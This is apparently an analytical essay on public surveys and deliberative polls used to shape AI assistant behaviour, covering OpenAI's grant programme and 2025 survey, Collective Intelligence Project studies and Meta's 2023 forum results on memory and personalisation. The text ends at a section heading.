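# Public deliberation and surveys on how AI systems should be designed

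## What the public is being asked, and why companies ask

Since 2023, several companies that build AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, have asked members of the public how those assistants should behave. In May 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a grant programme for experiments in public decision-making about AI. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), included a list of questions. The first, which concerns users most directly, was how far an assistant should adapt to a user's "tastes and preferences" and what boundaries, if any, there should be. Such adaptation is usually called personalisation, and it covers an assistant's answers, its tone, what it remembers and even the values it expresses.

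### Three cases that engineering does not settle

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant in March that she takes lithium, and in June asks it to plan a hiking holiday somewhere hot. If the assistant remembers, it can warn her that dehydration is dangerous for people taking lithium. But it might also mention her medication while her sister is reading over her shoulder, and it holds a psychiatric history she never meant to put on record. Engineers can build an assistant that remembers or one that forgets, and they can measure how often the stored detail is useful, but they cannot measure how much privacy that usefulness is worth. Health is a realistic example, since Pew Research Center (2026) devoted a June survey of 3,488 American adults to how people use chatbots for it.

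A frightened man might paste in a biopsy report and ask whether he will be all right. The assistant could start with the survival rate or the treatments, or ask how much he wants to know. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, offers some guidance. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the assistant may infer from context what tone a user wants, but that truthfulness is a default only an explicit instruction can change. This rules out a comforting lie, but it doesn't settle when presenting the facts in a gentle order becomes concealment. A more intelligent model would not resolve that question through intelligence alone, as OpenAI acknowledges: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make."

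Politics is harder still. Suppose a user who has talked like a convinced socialist for a year asks whether a rent-control measure on the ballot is a good idea. The assistant could argue from his premises, as a like-minded friend would, or set out the case on each side. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares what the large companies promise on election questions, but does not test how well their policies work. OpenAI wants its models to avoid political bias, Anthropic trains its assistant Claude not to volunteer political opinions, and Google wants its tools to offer a range of perspectives. The stated default at all three is therefore some form of neutrality. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec also lets a user steer the assistant's point of view on request, which one can defend as respect for the user or criticize as confirming what he already thinks. Researchers could find out whether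 agreeable assistants harden opinions, but no finding would settle the whole dispute.

### What I want for myself and what I want for everybody

A woman who takes lithium may want her own assistant to remember her medication, yet oppose having assistants remember health details for everyone who has not told them otherwise. She knows how to delete an entry and suspects that her teenage nephew does not. Her answers are consistent because they address different questions. She doesn't have to justify a preference about her own assistant, but she would have to give strangers reasons for a rule that applies to them.

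OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) drew nearly the same line. OpenAI argued that each user should be able to customise an assistant, even to say things that other people strongly disagree with. But it wanted limits, because extreme customisation would risk "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". It therefore proposed that people decide collectively on many of the defaults (how the assistant behaves until somebody changes a setting) and the hard bounds (what no setting unlocks). More customisation leaves less to decide collectively, but somebody must still choose the defaults and bounds. These choices also matter to some people who don't use the assistant and so can't change its settings. OpenAI spoke of people who use its systems or "are affected by" them, and the socialist's neighbours are affected because they vote in the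 same referendum.

The two kinds of question are easy to confuse. Discussing how OpenAI should choose the rules for its systems, its chief executive Sam Altman told Perrigo, in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, that AI "can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". But those preferences would still have to be turned into a rule. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 people, had the same difficulty. Participants ranked sample answers by their own taste, and the company used the rankings to revise defaults for all its users. It acknowledged that people had judged single answers without necessarily weighing the wider social effects.

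### The ways of asking

In a survey, researchers put the same questions to many people and count the answers, as Pew did in its study of chatbots and health. A survey records opinion as it stands, including the opinions of people who had never thought about a subject such as chatbot memory before being asked.

Survey results depend a lot on who is asked. In a stratified sample, the organisers choose certain traits, such as age and gender, and fill the places so that each trait is as common in the sample as in the population. If one adult in five is over 65, then twenty places in a sample of a hundred go to people over 65. The sample matches the population on the chosen traits, but it may not match on others, such as optimism about AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), some of the teams OpenAI funded found that people recruited online were more optimistic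 about AI than others, and that optimists were also more enthusiastic about how AI models behave.

A deliberative poll surveys a sample of the public twice. Between the two rounds, participants read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts, so that the second round captures their views after deliberation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) described two important safeguards in its report on a forum about AI glasses and other wearables. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and a control group that did not take part in the event filled in the questionnaires before and after it. If opinion shifts as much in the control group as among the participants, the discussion probably did not cause the shift.

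Surveys and deliberative polls mostly ask people to choose among answers written in advance. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which British voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break, even if an intermediate option would have had far more support. Their method lets people answer in their own words. A language model, the kind of software that powers ChatGPT, then drafts short statements that each express one viewpoint, and an algorithm assembles a slate, a small set of statements meant to represent the views of the whole population. A slate on health memory might contain three statements: that assistants should store nothing medical, that they should ask every time, and that they should keep whatever the user has not deleted. Nobody has to like the whole slate, but the hope is that every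 sizeable group finds its own view in it. Fish and colleagues were among the grant recipients, and they tried the method in a small pilot on the personalisation question.

### Why a company would ask

Early in 2023, before it had a method for consulting the public, OpenAI wrote that if it alone decided the limits on its systems, it would break a promise in its charter to "avoid undue concentration of power". In May, its nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000. Reuters' *OpenAI offers $100,000 grants for ideas on AI governance* (2023) reported that they came from a $1 million fund. The grants were for prototypes of a "democratic process", by which OpenAI meant that a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and reaches a decision by a transparent procedure.

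Applicants chose from eight questions or wrote their own. Besides personalisation, the listed questions covered when assistants may give medical, financial or legal advice, when they should offer emotional support, how they should handle the views of public figures, and whether their answers on human rights should change with the local culture. OpenAI encouraged questions that needed more than a yes or no answer. It limited the topic to model behaviour so that it could compare a model changed on the public's advice with an unchanged one. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code for others to use. Nearly 1,000 applications came from 113 countries, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten winners.

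In its 2023 terms, OpenAI said that progress in the methods mattered more than the answers, and that the experiments were "not (at least for now)" meant to bind its decisions. It also warned applicants against participation washing, which is consultation staged for appearance's sake. A sceptic will say that a company can easily do this when it keeps every decision in its own hands. In OpenAI's defence, handing decisions to untested prototypes would have been reckless, and it presented the programme as a complement to government regulation. The terms are consistent with both views.

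Companies also have commercial reasons to consult the public. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who worked on public consultation at Meta, the owner of Facebook, calls public anxiety about AI "a commercial risk for companies" and expects consultation to ease that anxiety and increase adoption. The admission is more telling because he advocates a kind of programme he helped to build. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives a milder reason, that companies need to learn what people expect of software that will act on their behalf.

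There is some public demand as well. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for an interested party, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a failed congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. The same voters put AI last on a list of 13 issues they cared about, so the wish for a say looks broad but may not be strong.

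### Two senses of legitimacy

Rose also writes of a crisis of legitimacy, a word people use in two senses. Imagine that the manager of a block of flats bans bicycles from the hallway. The rule has perceived legitimacy if the tenants believe she has the right to make it, which anyone can check by asking them. It has normative legitimacy if she really does have that right, and judging this requires reasons, such as what the lease allows, whether the tenants had a say, and how the rule treats someone who cannot carry a bicycle upstairs. Tenants may accept a ban the manager had no authority to impose, because she is pleasant and gave them a questionnaire first, or resent one that their own elected committee passed in proper form.

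Companies do not always make clear whether they are seeking public trust or the right to decide. In 2024, OpenAI reported a public perception, that one team's process was "trustworthy and legitimate". In its 2025 survey, it named greater legitimacy as a key goal and worried that a process with many automated parts might not provide enough of it, because people find such parts hard to interpret. That worry could be about trust or about the right to decide. A survey can measure trust, but establishing a right to decide also requires an argument, for which a survey can only provide evidence.

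### From grants to AI stand-ins

The exercises have grown since 2023, when OpenAI's grant teams ran their pilots and Meta held its forum on AI chatbots, described in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). In 2025 OpenAI ran its own survey. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* describes a deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India that six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, joined in November of that year. Anthropic has since reported a survey of the American public and a study in which an automated interviewer questioned 81,000 Claude users. In 2026 researchers went further and let AI systems speak for people. *Habermolt* (2026) presents AI representatives that deliberate in a person's absence and that the person can inspect and correct. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues,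 2026) tested a similar idea with 746 participants, most of whom preferred to take part themselves. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) built AI agents from the survey records of real Koreans and found that the agents did not reproduce those people's opinions.

### Where the views part

People disagree on three questions about what these surveys and deliberations achieve. One is whether people who feel represented have actually been represented. For example, a woman who wants an assistant to remember her medication securely and a neighbour who wants it to store nothing could both say that the statement "assistants should respect privacy" captures their view. A company that followed the statement would still have to disappoint one of them.

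Another question is whose answers should count. The candidates include paying users, everyone the systems affect, and the citizens of whichever country a company happens to ask. OpenAI's 2025 survey reached 19 countries but required participants to read English. When an AI answers in a person's place, its answer may also differ from the person's own.

The last question is whether companies must act on the public's answers. After OpenAI's survey, its internal reviewers decided which proposed changes to adopt, which to defer and which to set aside. Rose would like a standing council that moves "from public input toward public oversight". People who think consultation makes a company's choices legitimate have to say whether listening is enough or the public must also be able to overrule the company.

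## The case for asking a broad sample directly

A company needs to know what the public thinks before it can follow those views or justify ignoring them. People who favour surveys think the simplest way to find out, asking a large and varied group one person at a time, is also the best. *Global Dialogues*, which announced a recurring international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public consultations on AI, argues that a small percentage of the people affected by AI make the choices about it by default, and that this leaves blind spots. The organisation has since questioned about a thousand people at a time across some 70 countries. A group that large and dispersed could not meet in person every two months.

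Surveys are cheap mostly because the organisers don't need moderators, meeting halls or a weekend when everyone is free. A participant in a Global Dialogue spends between 15 minutes and an hour at a screen. Prolific, the company that recruits the participants, advertises complete results in weeks rather than months. This is a sales claim, but it is believable because an earlier survey by the project took two weeks.

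The best argument for using surveys to design assistants is that a survey can show people actual answers. Hardly anyone will object to an assistant being honest and kind to a frightened man with a biopsy report. But if the same people are shown four replies to him, they have to decide whether the survival rate belongs in the first line. An engineer can then see which reply they preferred and read their reasons.

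### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI built the survey it published in August 2025 around asking a broad sample of people directly. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, Britain, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could write the reasons for their answers in their own language.

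OpenAI showed participants invented prompts, the messages that a user types to an assistant, on subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement. One prompt was "would universal basic income help the us economy?" For each prompt, participants ranked four candidate answers by personal preference and explained their ranking. Each participant completed between five and 20 prompts, and none had to read the Model Spec.

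OpenAI reported in August that three of the four answers covered different realistic opinions on how best to reply, and that the fourth came from its own model GPT-4o. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's later description of the same data, instead reports that the four were drawn at random from a pool of answers written from different viewpoints. It is therefore unclear how often people were judging an answer that ChatGPT would have written.

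OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers according to the document. It called this the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

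People agreed four times in five with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not necessarily with the Spec itself. OpenAI concedes that a different model might interpret the document differently. For instance, under the Spec, assistants should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which is consistent with many rankings of answers. OpenAI had also already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. Random guessing would also have produced agreement half the time if OpenAI counted pairs of answers, as it did in its later work.

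The disagreements are probably more useful to a company, because they show where its guidelines may need to change. OpenAI used two methods to search the largest gaps for possible changes to the Spec. In one, a model proposed new wording and kept whatever brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher proposed changes after reading the participants' reasons, and a model checked whether the reasons supported them. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated search had missed. This is a good argument for collecting reasons as well as rankings. But OpenAI never showed participants the final wording of the proposals to check that it matched what they had meant.

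The prompts came from twelve principles in the Spec, including empathy, avoiding overstepping and a ban on helping with targeted political manipulation. None concerns memory. The survey therefore provides some evidence about the cases of the frightened man and the socialist, but very little about the woman who takes lithium.

### What makes an answer good

After participants ranked the answers to a prompt, OpenAI asked them to rate six criteria that an answer might meet, from -10 to 10. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative rating meant "avoid this", and the distance from zero showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. The cleaned collection, which Hitzig and colleagues published in January 2026, holds around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

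Unlike a ranking, the ratings record why people prefer an answer. Two people may prefer the same answer about universal basic income, one because it cites real trials and the other because it doesn't hint that poor people are lazy. A company that knew only which answer they preferred might copy its length, which was neither person's reason for choosing it.

A weakness of the design, though, is that when a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it. For example, a woman judging answers about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal might write that a good answer should explain the Islamic background, and give this an 8. Her rating shows that the criterion matters to her, but not whether the others who saw the prompt, about 17 people on average, would have given it an 8, a 0 or a -8. The fact that they didn't mention it isn't evidence either way, because it is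 much easier to agree with a criterion than to think of it.

This affects the scores that Hitzig and colleagues calculate from the criteria. For each criterion it meets, an answer earns points equal to the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 (10 × 1 = 10).

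Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the scores predict which answers people prefer, using 140 of the prompts and 982 people. Of these people, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297, from 31 countries, had not. Each ranked three versions of an answer: the crowd's original favourite, a rewrite that tried to meet more of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general improvement. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two versions a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores matched the order in the crowd's averaged ranking for about three in four pairs. They therefore predict average preferences better than individual ones, which is a drawback when the question is how far an assistant should adapt to the individual.

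Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version of the data, with at most four highly rated criteria per prompt, chosen to be compatible. One prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of its four criteria is a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another is affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. An answer probably couldn't fully do both. If the parent's religion teaches otherwise, meeting the second criterion would also put the sample's beliefs in place of the family's.

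### Letting participants write the statements

An obvious way to learn whether other people share a participant's idea is to show it to them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a survey that did this in June 2023, two years before OpenAI's own survey. It was a wiki-survey, a questionnaire that participants can add to as they fill it in. The 1,000 American participants matched the census on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them.

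Participants saw two possible endings at a time to a sentence about making AI safe for the public, which began "I want to make sure", and picked the one they preferred. They could also add an ending for other participants to compare. The organisers supplied 92 endings, and 44 from participants passed moderation, making 136. Each ending's score depended on how often it won and lost these comparisons.

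Participants wrote all five of the highest-scoring statements, which is a good reason to let them add their own. The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand these systems and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The lowest-scoring statement was a suggestion to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild". When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, those about oversight, public understanding and governance scored higher on average than any specific risk, including misuse.

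Statements that nobody could oppose tend to rank high in open lists. The fourth-placed statement was that AI should be "used to help (not hurt) people", which doesn't help engineers decide how to build an assistant. The organisers had hoped the results would guide the design of tests for AI models, but they acknowledged that the main concerns went beyond what such tests could cover. Comparing pairs also shows only which statements people prefer, so a statement can finish near the bottom even if most people accept it.

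The organisers also restricted the list by removing statements they thought nobody could act on, such as one participant's view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". That is a clear opinion, and a company would have liked to know how many people held it. Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI, and one made a remark that is more useful to a designer than the winning statement. She used ChatGPT daily, feared losing the ability to think critically, and saw herself "falling into that same trap".

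### Asking again

The 2023 report also recommended that every chatbot user know that a chatbot remembers nothing from previous days. Memory features have made that advice out of date, and opinions about assistants can become outdated just as fast. This is the best argument for surveys that organisers can afford to repeat. The Collective Intelligence Project launched Global Dialogues in February 2025, and it asks some questions in every round and adds others on current topics. Participants write answers in their own words on a platform called Remesh and rate one another's answers. Nobody can read a thousand answers, so software predicts how each person would have voted on the ones they didn't rate. The support reported for any one answer is therefore partly an estimate.

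The sixth round dealt with AI agents, programs that book, pay or negotiate for their users. The Collective Intelligence Project, which described the sample as stratified, reports in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that around eight in ten preferred an agent that asks permission before acting in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical steps, even if this made it slower. Because people accepted a slower agent in return, the result is more informative than a general wish for control would be. Among people who use AI at work every day, 94 per cent wanted a human to step in when the AI makes a mistake. Three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for its financial errors very important. Wanting human intervention or a refund involves no such trade-off, so those figures deserve less weight.

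Asking in many countries also revealed differences that an American survey would miss. In Asia, about one person in three trusted AI companies, and fewer trusted governments. In Europe, more people trusted governments than AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* suggests that the amount of oversight people ask for is often related to whether their society trusts companies or governments. If so, a single worldwide default for how often an agent must ask permission would suit some regions better than others.

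Repeating a survey is of little use, however, if the organisers report the results inconsistently. In the sixth round, 38 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, a summary of the 2025 rounds, gives 37 per cent, but the Project's review of the same year, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58 per cent. In the summary, 58 per cent is the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives, so someone seems to have mixed up the two questions. The review also reports over 10,000 participants in six rounds, while the summary reports just over 6,000 in seven. The smaller total looks right, because the Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* lists between 986 and 1,065 people for each of three rounds.

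### What people want from personalisation

People seem to like personalised AI in principle. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports broad support for it among 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. People agree less when they describe the assistant they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses an existing survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Its organisers had asked people to "imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave" and to describe, in two to five sentences, the character they wanted it to have. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter.

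People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Respondents directly disagreed about how human an assistant should seem. Many also separated what an assistant should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction researchers miss when they only ask people which of two answers they prefer. The survey responses averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Sorting them also took judgement, and two people coding the same sample agreed only moderately.

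The most detailed numbers are on political adaptation. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 7,434 Americans four of 20 disputed issues, such as abortion or gun control. For each issue, participants stated their position, read one AI answer to a question about it, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". Some answers argued for one side, while others were balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. On average, approval of the balanced answers was less than 10 per cent lower than approval of answers that took the reader's own side, and it differed by less than 5 per cent between the two sides.

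If those figures hold in daily use, an assistant that argued from the socialist's own premises would please him only slightly more than one that gave him both sides of rent control. This weakens the commercial case for adapting to users' politics. But the questions came from strangers on Reddit, and each participant read only one answer per issue. Someone who has talked to the same assistant for a year may be more disappointed when it declines to agree with him. Approval was also markedly lower for politically charged questions, and the socialist's question might well be one.

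Memory is harder to put into a survey question. *Biased or Personalized?*, a July 2026 study of how ChatGPT's memory affects 20 people who use it to develop software, found a preference for an assistant that remembers the project over one that remembers the person. One participant wanted it "to feel like a machine". In interviews with users of AI companions for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Another wanted to be able to mark stored information as outdated or wrong, and did not mention being asked. Whether these people gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question about memory would be largely accidental.

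Asking people to judge answers may not help either. In an experiment that ran over several sessions, *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people who talked to a chatbot with memory considered its answers as appropriate as people whose chatbot had no memory did, and did not regret what they had told it any more. Perhaps memory bothers people less in practice than in theory. Or they may worry about what the company keeps, which they cannot see in an answer. If so, ranking answers, as OpenAI had people do, would be a poor way to find out what they think about memory.

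Small changes of wording can turn a question about AI companionship into a different question. The survey items in *DeliberationBench* (2026) include a proposal that chatbots offer "friendly companionship only, not romantic relationships", and another that users may do as they like, including romance, provided they know that they are talking to a chatbot and that somebody designed it to behave as it does. A person could reasonably agree with both, since the first is about how companies should train chatbots and the second is about what informed adults may do with them.

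Estimates of AI companionship also vary with the definition. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI systems such as ChatGPT. In Global Dialogues, 67 per cent of participants worldwide said they used AI for emotional support at least once a month. Fifty-four per cent approved of AI companions for lonely people and 17 per cent approved of AI romantic partners, while 11 per cent would consider such a relationship themselves. Participants were far stricter about children, and 73 per cent wanted to actively discourage children from becoming attached to AI. Parents were more likely than other adults to use AI companions (54.5 per cent compared with 42.2 per cent) and were less strict about children using AI.

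## The case for letting people deliberate first

A survey also counts the answers of people who have never thought about the question, and those answers can depend on the wording or on what people read that morning. James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll and directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, wants companies to aim for "public consultations that are both representative and thoughtful", as he puts it in the lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*. He designed the deliberative poll to be both. Even a good survey, though representative, lets people answer without much thought, and public meetings, which may be thoughtful, attract people who already care.

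Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the alternative to deliberation as "a knee-jerk reaction". Suppose a pollster phones a woman who takes lithium and asks whether AI assistants should store health details. She says no, because she pictures a company selling her records. In a discussion, she might hear that an assistant that remembers she takes lithium could warn her about dehydration, that some assistants let users delete what they store, and that another participant's husband once read her chats. She might then say yes on certain conditions, or no for a better reason. Either answer is more useful to a company than her first one, because she has considered objections to it.

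The case for deliberation seems stronger for defaults than for settings people choose for themselves. A default mostly affects people who have never thought about the setting, and what similar people want after thinking about it is probably a better guide than what they say in ten seconds. When people choose a setting themselves, a quick preference is reason enough, so it seems right for a company to serve its customers according to the opinions they actually hold, even if they haven't spent a weekend discussing them.

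Some evidence suggests that people know little about AI, and sometimes have no opinion on how it should be designed, before they deliberate. Chang and colleagues report that before Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, nearly a quarter of the American participants had no opinion on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role. That share fell to 13 per cent afterwards. On most other questions, about nine in ten gave an opinion at the start, although only 34 per cent could identify what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, which is to produce false or nonsensical output. This lack of knowledge doesn't prove their answers were arbitrary, since a person can object to secret record-keeping without knowing how a language model works.

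### From the first questionnaire to the second

Meta held the 2023 forum over a weekend in October, separately in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In the United States, the polling company YouGov gave a first questionnaire to 4,082 members of its online panel, which people join voluntarily. Of these, 1,357 were interested in joining online discussions. The organisers invited 968 of them and kept the other 389 as a control group. In the end, 393 people took part, and about 240 members of the control group completed the second questionnaire.

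YouGov then weighted the answers, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily until the sample matched the population on traits such as age, gender and education. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results hold for the general population of each country. That conclusion is too strong, because weighting cannot correct for people's willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed across the four countries took part. About 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so enthusiasts were probably over-represented.

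In the questionnaire, people rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Participants then received a written and video briefing with background and arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. They discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not volunteered to talk, intervening when somebody was uncivil and moving the group on to the next proposal. Towards the end of each session, the group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a plenary session. After the weekend, the participants and the control group filled in the questionnaire again.

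### Subtracting the control group's change

Opinion may change between the two questionnaires even without a discussion, because of a scandal in the news or because the first questionnaire made people think about the subject. The control group provides an estimate of that change. In this invented example, people rate the proposal that assistants should ask before storing any medical information.

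| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5.0 | 6.2 | +1.2 |
| Control group | 5.1 | 5.6 | +0.5 |
| Effect of taking part | | | +0.7 |

The effect is the participants' change minus the control group's change, or 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 points. Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It assumes that without the forum, the participants would have changed as much as the control group did.

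Subtracting the control group's change can matter a great deal. In 2023, American participants rated a proposal that chatbots should use past conversations even if the user does not know. Their average rating fell by nearly one point, from 5.11 to 4.15, but the control group's also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. Taking part therefore lowered the rating by about 0.6 points, and more than a third of the participants' drop would probably have happened without any discussion.

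The calculation is less reliable when the two groups start with different ratings, as they did in Germany on 13 of 36 proposals. One of these would let people use chatbots to help with their relationships without the other person knowing. German participants' ratings hardly changed, from 3.16 to 3.04, while the control group's fell from 3.88 to 3.31. The calculated effect is +0.45, probably because the control group's first ratings were unusually high and its second ratings were closer to normal, not because discussion made Germans more favourable to such secrecy.

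### What Meta's 2023 forum found about personalisation

Six of the proposals covered what a chatbot may use to adapt to its user. Each cell below gives the share of participants in favour before and after the event, then the effect in points on the 0 to 10 scale, after subtracting the control group's change. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

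| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user does not know | 42→30%, −1.15* | 34→25%, −0.46 | 45→38%, −0.49* | 44→34%, −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user knows | 78→78%, +0.05 | 77→74%, −0.39 | 73→84%, +0.90* | 67→75%, 0.00 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can see and delete them | 77→83%, +0.57* | 78→81%, +0.33 | 75→88%, +0.99* | 67→78%, +0.51* |
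| Use other data, such as online activity | 70→65%, −0.16 | 33→32%, −0.11 | 57→59%, +0.24 | 47→43%, −0.04 |
| Use such data with the user's permission | 84→83%, +0.22 | 59→58%, +0.12 | 72→80%, +0.27 | 68→71%, +0.23 |
| Prioritise standard answers that do not rely on user data | 51→61%, +0.51* | 49→57%, +0.39 | 53→57%, +0.18 | 59→65%, +0.39 |

The clearest result is that support for secret memory fell after discussion in all four countries, and in three of them ratings fell significantly more than in the control group. Discussion also made memory more attractive in Brazil, Spain and the United States when users could see and delete what the chatbot had kept. When users were only told about the memory, discussion had this effect only in Spain. These results suggest that people come to value deletion as a safeguard once they have talked about memory.

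The percentages alone can mislead. American support for AI memory with the user's knowledge rose from 67 to 75 per cent, but the measured effect of deliberation was zero because the average rating rose by only 0.09 points, the same as in the control group. Some of the rise in support came from people who had no opinion before the event and formed one by the end.

People's views on the use of online activity depended far more on which country they lived in than on whether they had deliberated. After a weekend of discussion, Brazilians were still twice as likely as Germans to favour it. A company that could make only one improvement to a survey on this question would do better to add countries than discussion.

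In every country, majorities favoured both personalisation with permission and standard answers that ignore user data. In Brazil, 83 per cent favoured one and 61 per cent the other, so at least 44 per cent must have favoured both. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants accepted the use of their data but did not want it to happen by default, which would make the two answers consistent. But the forum did not ask which default people wanted, and some participants could have agreed with both proposals simply because both sounded reasonable.

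For the woman who takes lithium, these results favour an assistant that tells her what it remembers and lets her delete it. None of the proposals distinguished her medication from her taste in films, so we can't tell whether participants would have wanted stricter rules for health information. The results apply somewhat more directly to the frightened man with the biopsy report. Participants considered whether a chatbot should use a person's emotional cues to steer the conversation and offer support, if the person knows it is doing so. Approval after the event ranged from 61 per cent in the United States to 76 per cent in Germany, and discussion raised ratings by about 0.6 points in Germany and Spain.

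The forum also covered cultural adaptation, specifically whose perspectives a chatbot should present. After deliberating, between 57 and 68 per cent of people in each country wanted chatbots to draw on organisations local to the user, unless those organisations' views conflicted with human rights or marginalised some groups. Without that condition, support was between 27 and 46 per cent. The largest effect in Germany, one point, was on a related proposal that chatbots should take information primarily from the user's national organisations. Just over half of that effect came from a fall in the control group's rating, and the two groups' ratings had again differed at the start.

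### How often discussion changes an answer

The published comparison covers 36 proposals in four countries, or 144 possible effects. Thirty were statistically significant, about one in five, while chance alone would produce around seven. Discussion therefore changed some answers, but not most. Americans changed least, with significant effects on four proposals, and Spaniards changed most, with eleven. Some smaller changes may have gone undetected. With groups of this size, even an effect of nearly half a point could miss significance, as happened in Germany with the proposal on secret memory.

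Chang and colleagues argue that an opinion left unchanged by deliberation is still worth knowing, because participants have kept it after hearing the arguments against it. I expect engineers to care whether an opinion has been tested this way, since one that survives objections is safer to build on. A supporter of plain surveys could reply that if a weekend of briefings and argument leaves four in five answers roughly the same, a questionnaire would have found those answers more cheaply. But nobody can tell beforehand which fifth of the answers will change.

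Participants' views on chatbot disclosure changed in the way advocates of deliberation hope. Before the event, 34 per cent of Americans and 22 per cent of Spaniards wanted a chatbot to say that it is a bot every time it answers. Afterwards, 19 and 6 per cent did, and more people wanted occasional reminders. In both countries, the shift towards fewer reminders was significantly larger than in the control group. Discussion may have led people to consider how tedious it would be to read the same notice many times in an evening.

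But discussion did not remove the effects of wording. After the weekend, 38 per cent of Brazilians agreed that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships", while 64 per cent agreed that users, informed or not, should be able to interact with chatbots in any way they want within legal bounds. Romance with a chatbot is legal, so the more popular proposal permits it too. The mention of romance probably explains most of the difference, although some people may also have wanted the legal limit. In Germany the gap between the two proposals shrank from 24 percentage points to 10. In Spain it shrank from 20 points to 10, but the control group's average ratings converged more than the participants' did, so discussion probably wasn't the cause.

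### Agents, memory and culture in 2024

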